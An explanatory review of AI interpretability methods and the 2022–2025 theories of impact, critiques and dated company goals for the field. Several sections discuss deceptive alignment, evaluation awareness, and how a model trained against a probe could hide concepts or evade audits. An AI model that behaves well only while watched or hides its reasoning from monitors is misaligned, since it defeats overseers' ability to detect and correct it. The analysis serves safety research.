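# Early Roadmaps and Theories of Impact for AI Interpretability, Checked Against Results to 2026

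## What interpretability is and how its tools work

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its behaviour, using the numbers inside the model as well as its inputs and outputs. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a model by breaking it into parts and explaining how they interact. Many people who worry about advanced AI have hoped that this work would make AI safer, and some of them wrote down how. Neel Nanda's 2022 longlist collected theories of impact, which are arguments for how a line of research would reduce the risks of AI. Evan Hubinger's tech tree, from the same year, laid out the order in which different kinds of understanding would have to be reached. In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set a goal for 2027 in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

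### Why a model's workings are written down nowhere

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An engineer can't trace its output to a line of code, as they could if a banking app refused a transfer. During training, a program feeds the network a piece of text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Amodei describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Developers design the training procedure, but as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

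Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and copy out every number. The model splits a text into words and word fragments, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention components move information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of artificial neurons process the information at each position. The final layer produces a score for every possible next word. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one text to the next, activations change with every word, and they have no labels to show what they represent.

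A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept, such as "this text is in French" or "Texas". Most researchers picture a feature as a direction in the space of all possible activations. An old observation about word representations supports this view. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". On this view, the activations at any moment are roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The term is still loosely defined, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without committing to one.

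### Superposition

A model would be easiest to read if each concept had its own neuron, a single number that rose whenever the concept was present. Some neurons come close to this, but most in language models do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

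The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in networks small enough to inspect in full. One network had to compress five features into two numbers. It kept only the two most important features when all five were present most of the time, but stored more than two, in overlapping directions, when each feature was rare.

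A network can store two features in one number with few errors if the features rarely appear together. Suppose the features have strengths f₁ and f₂, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. It reads the first feature as h if h is positive and as zero otherwise, and reads the second the same way from −h. If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and both readings are right. If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and both readings are wrong, which researchers call interference. But if each feature appears in one text out of a hundred, independently of the other, both appear in only one text out of ten thousand. Replacing negative values with zero is essential. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that without this step, any linear reading loses at least half of the variation in each feature. With thousands of numbers, there is room for a vast number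 of directions almost at right angles to one another, so a network can store many more features than it has numbers.

For a model this is an economy: according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), superposition allows more concepts for a given amount of computing power. For anyone trying to read the model it is a serious nuisance, and most of the tools below are ways around it. (It may not be the only culprit. Bricken and colleagues still got neurons with mixed meanings after they had forced superposition out of a network.)

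### Five tools and one prompt

When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, is given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". It seems to first identify the state as Texas, a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it may instead have memorised the ending from a very similar sentence in its training data. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes out, can confirm that the answer is right but have trouble telling these two explanations apart. White-box methods use the model's internals.

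A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. No published probe for the Dallas prompt seems to exist, but researchers could build one by running the model on a few hundred sentences about Texas and a few hundred about other places, recording the activations at one layer, and subtracting the average for the other places from the average for Texas. The result is a direction, and they would then measure how far the activations on the Dallas prompt point that way. A high score would mean that the activations contain information about Texas, but not that the model uses it to arrive at Austin, which is why Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature. A probe can also miss parts of a concept that its examples leave out. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that might hold separate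 concepts for cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as a metaphor, where a probe built from one could miss the others.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers do not have to choose the concept beforehand. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It approximates the list of activations x as x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength on the text at hand. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild x accurately while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. The dictionary needs more features than the layer has neurons so that overlapping concepts can be separated. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. On the Dallas prompt, researchers would hope to find a short list of active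 features, including one for Texas. The features come without names, so a person or another AI model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it. The label can make the feature seem more clear-cut than it is.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a pattern in its activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than any probe score that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because editing a pattern that merely accompanied the answer would not have changed the answer.

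A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a step of computation. An attribution graph is a diagram of the circuits at work on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to make one in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace a model's blocks of neurons with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to imitate the computation in those blocks. The resulting replacement model has more readable parts. They run the prompt, add correction terms for the replacement model's errors, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by the weight of the connection. These contributions are the arrows of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes all but those that matter most to the answer, and people then group related features by hand.

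In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas prompt, one chain of arrows leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital". The two chains meet at "say Austin". There is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the graph shows both suspected routes in use. The graph depicts the replacement model, so it remains a hypothesis about the original model until steering experiments confirm it. It also holds fixed which earlier words the attention components drew on, without explaining why they drew on them. The website Neuronpedia has an interactive graph of the same prompt for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind.

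These methods all produce scores, lists or diagrams that a researcher has to interpret, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Nobody has a correct description to compare with, so both models are trained to improve a score based on how well the activation is rebuilt. An invented example of a description for the Dallas prompt is "a factual question about a US state capital; Texas; the next word is probably Austin". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a description can score well without being readable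 or related to the activation's content. They keep the descriptions readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries of text. The descriptions still sometimes contain made-up details, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), produces single words. For every word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. On a prompt about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens picks up "spider", which is the intermediate step, as Texas is in the Dallas example.

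### Three aims that forecasts run together

Full reverse-engineering is the most ambitious use of these tools. Sharkey and colleagues divide it into breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. By their standard, understanding a network should let someone predict the model's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other concrete goal. A complete account would also let someone show that the model lacks a particular mechanism. For example, someone who knew everything the model does with cities could say that it contains no rule for giving certain users the wrong capital.

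Finding a particular problem doesn't require explaining the whole network. A developer who fears that a model lies, for example, can build a detector just for lying. The detector's usefulness depends on how many lies it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Researchers can measure this in an auditing game, an experiment in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. Nobody knows how many flaws a real model has, so a detector that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that its miss rate is known.

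Sometimes researchers already know about a problem and use interpretability tools to explain it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's native language was not English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples. The tool only had to provide a good guess, because the researchers could confirm it by checking the training data.

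Success at one of these aims is weak evidence about the others, yet forecasts mix them. Amodei's essay describes a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", which is reverse-engineering, but its goal for 2027 is to detect problems. Researchers also have to divide their time among the aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a team's move to "a more pragmatic vision", which uses tasks on current models to test whether a method works.

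### Deceptive alignment

Concern about deceptive alignment did much to make people want to look inside models. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it understands the training process and is playing along with it. It has goals its developers did not intend, and has worked out that bad behaviour would lead training to change those goals. It gives the answers its developers want, as would a model with the intended goals, so both earn the same reward and training does not favour the honest one. Testing before release does not distinguish them either if the deceptive model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Until the deceptive model judges that it is safe to misbehave, the two differ only internally.

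Amodei compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, in that the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them. He concedes in the same essay that in 2025 there was no solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world conditions, and that the theoretical arguments convince some people completely and seem laughable to others. He attributes this disagreement to the models' opacity, which makes the danger hard to demonstrate or rule out.

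People who hope that white-box methods could settle the matter assume that activations are harder to fake than words. This is reasonable under ordinary training, which rewards only outputs and so puts no pressure on a model to disguise its activations. This no longer holds once developers penalise a model for what a probe detects. In the cat example from Astral Codex Ten, such a penalty could lead the model to store "cat" in a different direction, where the old probe no longer finds it.

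### From vision models to written descriptions

- 2014–2020: Researchers studied models that classify images and found neurons for recognisable things, such as wheels and cars. They also traced some connections: a car neuron responded when wheel neurons were active below it. Olah led much of this work, first at Google and then at OpenAI.
- 2021: The newly founded Anthropic turned to language models, where Olah's team found simple mechanisms for copying and for continuing patterns, along with a great many neurons that made no sense on their own.
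- September 2022: Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy models.
- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract readable features from a one-layer language model.
- 2024: Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, and released "Golden Gate Claude", a version steered so hard towards one feature that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.
- March 2025: Lindsey and colleagues published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the one for Dallas.
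- May 2026: Anthropic released natural language autoencoders, and in July the Jacobian lens.

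## The 2022 predictions and their critics

Several of the arguments in Nanda's longlist go back to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), in which Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote up a long exchange with Olah, who was then at OpenAI. Hubinger cautioned that the account was an interpretation and that Olah might not hold every view in it. The account lists four ways interpretability could make advanced AI safer, in Olah's order of importance.

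### Olah's four benefits

Olah put auditing first. A developer would examine what a system had learned before releasing it and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and train another. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", after the free second shot in golf, and says it requires that the model not be trying to deceive the tools. Olah's team measured its progress with auditing games. One researcher might make an image classifier label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague would have to identify the change without looking at the classifier's mistakes.

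The next expected benefit was that machine learning researchers could design models deliberately, instead of mostly trying things and keeping whatever scored well on benchmarks. If they understood why a model worked, they would also know more about how it might fail. Olah expected attitudes to change too. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger bridge, but someone who has watched an engineer analyse a structure will notice when nobody has done so.

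The third benefit was feedback on a model's process as well as its answers, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. Olah and his co-authors had already recognized the danger that the model might learn to look right in the researchers' display without being right. The fourth was "microscope AI", in which developers would train a model to predict data, look inside it, and use what it had learned to make their own decisions, instead of building an agent that acts in the world. Olah compared Google Translate with an interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside it. He mostly agreed that microscopes would lose out to agents commercially, so he placed his hopes in the other three benefits.

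Olah also made an unusually hopeful forecast about how difficult interpretability would be. He thought people could turn a neural network into readable code, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. He also expected models to become easier to interpret as they improved, up to about human level. His theory was that weak models lack room for the full concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Beyond human level, the concepts would stay crisp but become alien to us. His example was that the vision model InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet, but this comparison is weak evidence for a trend that extends to human-level AI.

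Hubinger asked whether this work would speed up AI development, and Olah thought it probably would. He was willing to accept that because he expected the benefit and the harm to come together. If deliberate design works better than automated trial and error, AI will advance faster, but researchers will also understand their models. If it doesn't, interpretability won't speed up AI development but can still help with auditing.

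### Nanda's longlist

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, Nanda (2022) collected the arguments then in circulation, crediting Hubinger's account for several of them. Nanda was working at Anthropic but posted the list on 11 March 2022 as a personal, early-stage collection, and later recalled writing it in one to three hours. Nanda had not thought hard about the categories, and the entries overlap, but they fall roughly into six groups.

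The auditing group begins with Olah's mulligan. "Auditing for deception" requires less than a full audit, since the auditor only has to find signs of deception. Nanda thought it might be enough to identify the features and circuits in random parts of the model, and offered the idea in case interpretability turned out harder than hoped. "Auditing a training run" moves the check earlier, so that a developer can abandon a bad run before spending much on it and try a different set-up. In "training AIs to interpret other AIs", people would give interpretability tools to trustworthy AIs of roughly human ability, which would use them to examine more powerful ones.

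Two theories hold that interpretability could help alignment research. The "force-multiplier" argument is that researchers learn more from each experiment if they can see what went wrong inside a model when it gives a misaligned answer. The other is that researchers could use interpretability to look for real examples of dangers that are so far only theoretical, such as a model that has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. Clear examples might persuade sceptics to work on the problem and make it easier to agree on a slowdown in AI development.

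Five more theories put the tools to work during training:

- *Improving human feedback.* People would reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons.
- *Informed oversight.* In schemes where each generation of AI helps to train the next, every step would include a check that the system is aligned.
- *Interpretability tools in the loss function.* The loss is the score that training tries to reduce, and developers would add the tool's reading to it. In the ambitious version, the tool is too good for the model to game. In the modest version, gaming it is possible but costly, so training leans towards honest models.
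- *Intervening on training.* Developers would notice misalignment early, before the model is good enough to hide it.
- *Eliciting latent knowledge.* The problem here is to get a model to report what it knows, when it could instead report what a human would believe. A model of the second kind has to work out the truth and then simulate a human, so a full explanation of its behaviour should be longer. Training would penalise long explanations. (A reader objected that a model could imitate the human without consulting the truth at all.)

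Nanda hoped people could predict how future systems would behave from something like scientific laws of how models work and change with size. A related theory is that understanding a model would help people forecast sudden jumps in its abilities, or catch them during training. Microscope AI, in which people learn from models, is a separate group. When a reader complained that the list had left out the chance to greatly speed up the sciences, Nanda replied that this came under microscope AI.

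The theories about institutions and culture depend on more people cooperating. Rival developers might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's systems. Customers and colleagues might come to expect a company to interpret a model before releasing it, and regulators could require more if companies had the tools to comply. The two "cultural shift" entries are Olah's hopes for deliberate design and for the bridge-builder's unease. The "epistemic learned helplessness" entry is a half-joking question: in what world would understanding these systems not help?

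Nanda counted 19 theories. Their ranking comes from a small discussion group whose members scored each theory out of ten. Copies of the post without formatting seem to list 22 theories, because two sub-points about threat models look like separate entries and because the post has an unranked twentieth entry, "eliciting latent knowledge", which was probably added later.

| Group | Theories, with place in the ranking |
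|---|---|
| Auditing | Auditing for deception (2), auditing (3), training AIs to interpret other AIs (9), auditing a training run (10) |
| Help to alignment research | Force-multiplier (1), evidence for or against threat models (4) |
| Use in training | Informed oversight (5), intervening on training (6), improving human feedback (8), tools in the loss function (13), eliciting latent knowledge (unranked) |
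| Prediction of future systems | Better prediction (7), forecasting discontinuities (11) |
| Institutions and culture | Norm setting (12), better understanding of failures (14), awareness of ignorance (16), enabling regulation (18), cooperation between actors (19) |
| Learning from models | Microscope AI (17) |
| Catch-all | Epistemic learned helplessness (15) |

These scores are the quick opinions of a few people, and Nanda warned readers not to take them seriously, but they do show what interpretability enthusiasts cared about. No theory about institutions or culture ranked above twelfth, and full auditing was the most divisive of the highly rated theories.

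Almost every entry describes what interpretability "can" or "may" do, with no date or threshold, so it claims only that a route to impact exists. One convincing case can confirm that claim, while several years without one count against it but can't refute it. In a later review, Nanda stood by the general point that interpretability can help in many ways, but was unsure how much it is worth thinking about theories of impact day to day.

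### Hubinger's tech tree

Three months after the longlist, Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) arranged the problems in eight levels. In strategy games, a tech tree shows which inventions a player needs to unlock others. Hubinger could imagine feeling good about humanity's chances only in worlds with powerful tools for looking inside models. Without them, developers would have to get a model's internal structure right on the first try, and he doubted that humanity gets much right that way.

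The tree depends on a distinction between best-case and worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means choosing a part of a model and understanding it. "This neuron detects cats" is a best-case claim, and a researcher can check it by studying one neuron. Worst-case transparency means establishing whether something exists anywhere in the model, as in "some neuron detects cats". If C(n) stands for "neuron n detects cats", the best-case claim is C(n₁) for one particular neuron n₁, and the worst-case claim is ∃n C(n), "there is an n such that C(n)". One lucky find proves the worst-case claim if it is true. If it is false, the researcher has to show ∀n ¬C(n), that no neuron anywhere detects cats. Safety usually requires a result of this negative kind, since a developer wants to know that no part of the model is dangerous. (The names are a little misleading, since neither has to do with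 how badly things turn out. One reader proposed "partial" and "comprehensive" instead.)

Hubinger also distinguishes three capabilities that tools might have. Inspection examines a trained model. Training process transparency explains when and why the model's features developed. Robust-to-training transparency means that the tools stay accurate after developers train a model against their readings. Suppose a tool shows that a model has the goal of getting gold coins, and the developers penalise the model until the reading disappears. If the tool is robust to training, the model no longer has that goal. Otherwise, the model may still have it, as strongly as before, in a form the tool can't detect.

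| Level | What success means | Builds on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Best-case inspection | Researchers can explain most of the main parts of most trained models | |
| 2. Best-case training process | They can explain most of the main changes during training, and what caused them | 1 |
| 3. Best-case robust-to-training | They can train a chosen part to have a property, and the tool's reading stays true | 2 |
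| 4. Worst-case inspection, non-deceptive models | They can reliably tell whether a model has a property anywhere in it | 1, probably through 3 |
| 5. Worst-case training process, non-deceptive models | They can also tell what in training gave the model that property | 2 and 4 |
| 6. Worst-case robust-to-training, non-deceptive models | They can reliably train a whole model to have or lack a property | 3 and 5 |
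| 7. Worst-case training process, deceptive models | They can detect deceptive alignment as it develops, even if the model tries to hide it | 5 |
| 8. Worst-case robust-to-training, deceptive models | They can train deception out of a model that already has it | 6 and 7 |

Hubinger thought level 1 was the most achievable. The only obstacle he saw was scale, which more researchers and some automation could overcome. He thought level 1 would help alignment research in the way Nanda's "force-multiplier" describes, but would not guarantee anything about deception, because a model that knew about the tools could simply avoid thinking about deception very often.

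Level 2 already had an example in induction heads, which are attention components that continue patterns (after "A B … A", they predict "B"). Olsson and colleagues had found that these heads appear suddenly during training in essentially all language models that have them. Level 3 had seen almost no progress. Hubinger expected level 3 to require level 2, because someone who knows why training changed a weight can tell whether the change made the model clearer or exploited a flaw in the interpretability tool. He suggested starting by training a small model until some measure showed only copying components, then examining what the model was really doing.

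Levels 4 and 5 would let a developer find out, for example, whether a model knows a certain fact or runs its own search for ways to reach a goal, and what in the training data led to that. Hubinger recommended auditing games as practice, since an opponent can hide a flaw anywhere. But both levels work only on models that are not deceptive, and a developer without level 7 can't tell whether a model is deceptive.

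Level 6 offers a way round this, so Hubinger calls it the tipping point, where "solving alignment is solidly within reach". Developers at level 6 still could not see through a deceptive model, but they could stop one from forming. A model needs certain properties before it becomes deceptive, such as long-range planning, because a model that cares only about its present task gains nothing by behaving well now to misbehave later. In what Hubinger calls precursor checking, developers could look for long-range planning from the start of training and train it away while the model was still honest. This fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor, which he says might happen if a model with short plans cooperated with later versions of itself. Developers would also need to know what sort of model they wanted, which he considers the easier problem.

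Hubinger thinks level 7 is harder than level 6 because the tools have to withstand an intelligent model. At level 6 they have to withstand gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in training. Gradient descent has direct access to the model's internals and a great deal of computing power, but it is a simple process that works in small steps people may be able to follow. An intelligent model could resolve to behave well until something very strange happens, and only then reconsider, which leaves little for a tool to find in the meantime. Hubinger compares this to beating a lie detector, which he guesses people could learn to do just by reasoning about how it works. Level 8, the "holy grail", would let developers turn any model into whatever sort they asked for.

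The tree has no dates, and Hubinger expected partial progress on several levels at once. Its order can still be checked, as can the claim that progress on lower levels speeds up progress on higher ones. The reader who proposed the new names doubted that claim and expected comprehensive understanding to require a fundamentally different approach. If so, the field could do years of good work on levels 1 and 2 and get no closer to level 4. Another reader pointed out that tools that work on one model design might have to be rebuilt for the next.

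### Whether to audit a finished model or train with the tools

Nanda's discussion group had split over where to use interpretability. Nanda much preferred auditing a trained model, and doubted that any tool would keep working if it were used in training. Since ordinary training puts no pressure on activations, Nanda thought that even a very capable deceptive model might not know how to hide its deception from interpretability tools, just as a person wouldn't know how to hide deceptive thoughts from aliens with sophisticated instruments for reading minds.

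Others in the group held the reverse view. They thought a model that knew about the scans might learn to act on habits formed in advance, without any deceptive thought when it acted. They also thought an imperfect tool could still work in the training loop. A model would presumably have to be a clumsy deceiver before it became a skilled one, so if the tool reliably penalised clumsy deceivers, training might never produce a skilled one.

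Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed with them for another reason. He argued that even a perfect audit is unnecessary if the model is safe. If the model is dangerous, the developer withholds it, but a less careful company then builds and releases something similar. The audit changes the outcome only if people were unsure about the danger, the evidence convinces most of them, and the resulting delay is long enough to solve the problem. Using the tools in training depends on fewer conditions, because it helps as long as they prevent deception that training would otherwise produce. Shah saw no reason not to do both, but would have chosen training if he had to put all the effort into one.

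Charlie Steiner, another commenter, added that a failed audit is useful only to a developer who understands the failure. Retraining with the same method is likely to go wrong in the same way, which is a serious problem for the mulligan, or second attempt at training. One answer was that all the major companies might adopt the tools, or that a company well ahead of its rivals would have time to try again. A year later Shah decided that the original comment had understated the value of auditing, since competitors who know that a company audits its models thoroughly may feel less pressure to race it.

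Nanda and Shah were largely answering different questions. Nanda's doubt is about whether training against a tool breaks it, which experiments can settle and later ones have begun to test. Shah's is about what other companies do after an audit fails, which no experiment on a model can settle. Both could be right, in which case neither use of the tools would be worth much on its own.

### The 2023 critique

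In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the whole longlist in *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* and rejected most of it. Segerie had taught interpretability and steered students towards it, and now regretted having done so as often. Fourteen of the 16 final projects on a recent AI safety training course had been about interpretability. Segerie warns at the start of the post that its claims are deliberately on the strong side.

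Segerie's main complaint is that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. Companies that checked their models for bad behaviour did so by talking to them. Researchers had just found attacks that worked on the leading chatbots, without studying the models' internals, and Segerie suspected that safety researchers would have been thrilled by the same result if it had come from interpretability. Interpretability also tended to explain behaviour after it had been observed rather than predict it. Nanda had cited induction heads as evidence that models can gain abilities suddenly, but researchers could see the jump by measuring performance during training, and looking inside only showed which components appeared at the same time.

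Segerie's case against auditing for deception borrows from Hubinger. Segerie judged that the field had reached level 2 of the tech tree and that only levels 7 and 8 offered any means of dealing with deception. This omits precursor checking, which was Hubinger's whole reason for calling level 6 the tipping point, though level 6 was also a long way off. Segerie also borrows an argument that is harder to answer, that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone scans it. The model may only have concluded that pleasing its overseers is a good general policy, and may have no plan for seizing power, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

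Segerie's strongest criticism is of "enumerative safety", the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature for guns may mean only that the model can recognise a gun. Danger also comes from combinations of features and from how a model uses things outside itself. For example, a model can follow a recipe from a book without containing the recipe. Segerie also doubted that full reverse-engineering would ever be worth the effort. One well-known study had traced the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Segerie estimated that explaining this circuit properly would take a three-hour video, and the study still did not show why those two names were the candidates in the first place.

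Segerie also argued that interpretability could do harm by giving people a false sense of control, helping companies look responsible, and making AI more capable. Segerie noted that work on induction heads had already led to better model designs. Segerie would have preferred researchers to monitor models' written reasoning, work on governance, and aim for a world in which nobody has to look inside a model to trust it.

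Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo thought interpretability was the most promising route to a principled understanding of deep learning, which was reason enough to pursue it, although he agreed that too many junior researchers had chosen it. Segerie answered that anyone could defend any research programme in the same way. That objection seems partly right. Ngo's argument supports funding some interpretability research, but it is not a reason to believe any particular entry on Nanda's list.

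Shah defended the work more concretely, arguing that it could create new abilities for other safety methods to use. In debate, for example, where two AIs argue in front of a judge, each might be able to criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. After a dangerous incident, investigators might find out whether the model had been deceptive or had made a mistake. Shah did not try to plan backwards from such uses, because nobody could say which tools a few more years would bring. He also noted that Segerie's worries about misuse and about models learning to fool the tools apply to almost any attempt to build an aligned model. Segerie partly agreed, and confirmed thinking that most alignment work matters less than governance. Hubinger objected to how Segerie had used the tech tree. Detecting deception with interpretability is very hard, but he thought other methods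 were even harder.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, came closer to agreeing with the critique. Greenblatt thought that mechanistic interpretability would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. The standard Greenblatt proposed was that researchers should be able to explain a randomly chosen part of a model so well that a model built from such explanations would perform like one trained with 90 per cent of the original computing power. For a model with a trillion weights, the full explanation might run to at least 200,000 pages. Published explanations fell far short of this standard, even though their authors had chosen which parts to explain. Greenblatt was more hopeful about methods that start from a model's overall behaviour and do not try to account for every part. Few people in the exchange set a standard that later measurements could be checked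 against, and Greenblatt's was the most exact.

Nanda largely agreed with Ngo and Shah, though he later changed his mind about some of what interpretability could achieve.

The critique also makes forecasts, and these can fail as easily as Nanda's. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply, gives a fair reading of what such a critique has to show: that interpretability makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. On that reading one success would not refute it, but regular use would. Segerie's more specific claims are easier to check:

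- For most safety tasks, some method that does not use interpretability will work better.
- If a company discovers deception in one of its models, it will more likely have done so by prompting the model than by interpretability alone.
- Interpretability will explain surprising behaviour after other methods have found it, and will not predict it.
- Listing a model's features and looking for dangerous ones will not make the model safe.
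- The first AIs able to carry out a catastrophic plan will have to write out much of their reasoning in understandable English, and monitoring that text will be easier than probing activations. Segerie gave the underlying hypotheses about 60 per cent; Fabien Roger, the researcher who had proposed them, gave 20.
- People will not learn radically new things about the world by reading a model's internals. Go players, for example, learn from how Go programs play.
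- Insights from interpretability will be easier to use for making AI more capable than for overseeing it.
- Interpretability will probably never do as much for coordination as the public statement on AI risk that many experts signed in 2023.

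## Dated goals from company leaders and how to check them

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic set dates for their goals. Amodei's 2027 goal is the best known, but OpenAI's plan came first. Nanda, Hubinger and Segerie made predictions without dates, so none of these predictions will plainly fail on a particular day.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI gave a new team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that they could trust it, and then use vast computing power to have it solve the rest of the problem.

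The team planned to use interpretability in the checking stage, automating the search for "problematic internals" alongside a search for bad behaviour. It would then train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether its methods caught them. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike explained that the team needed evidence not shaped by training to catch deceptive alignment, and that looking inside the model could provide it.

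Leike had modest expectations for interpretability, which he called "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He thought there was a good chance of solving alignment from behaviour alone. But researchers can measure every neuron in a model exactly and change any value they like, and he thought it would be crazy not to use that. He thought the field did not yet have any "slam dunk" results on language models. He said one would involve studying a very large reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, and discovering something about it that nobody knew, ideally some bad behaviour that it encourages.

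The team had already tried automated interpretability. GPT-4 was given examples of what activated each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 and wrote an explanation, which a language model then scored. Leike admitted that most of the explanations were not very good, partly because most neurons have no simple meaning. The method was attractive because a program can go through every neuron in a model, which is too many for people to examine.

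Leike also told Filan that the team wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would align its automated researcher, to have mostly finished building it by mid-2026, and to have solved the core technical problems by mid-2027. OpenAI added in a footnote that a solution would have to convince the machine learning and safety community. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

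The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded what was left of the group of about 25 people and moved them to other work. The company had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never got close to that, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year or a total spread over four years. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left the company by August. These events are evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but not much evidence about whether automated interpretability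 could have done its part, because the team barely had time to try it.

### Amodei's goal and Amodei's bet

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on 24 April 2025, contains a dated goal and a dated bet that people often confuse. The goal is for Anthropic to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would also "bet strongly" that, if progress continued at the same rate, interpretability would become "a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI" within 5 to 10 years (between April 2030 and April 2035). He calls this an "MRI for AI".

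Amodei's bet is a forecast, but the 2027 goal is not, because a company can set a goal it expects to miss and he gives no odds of meeting this one. The two statements are consistent only if the goal is easier to achieve than what the bet predicts. The goal is to detect that something is wrong, while the bet is about diagnosing what is wrong and perhaps why. The bet also covers "very advanced" AI, which may be harder to examine than the models of 2027.

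Neither statement promises a full explanation of a model, though press coverage sometimes suggested otherwise. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reports the goal accurately in the text but greatly exaggerates it in the headline.

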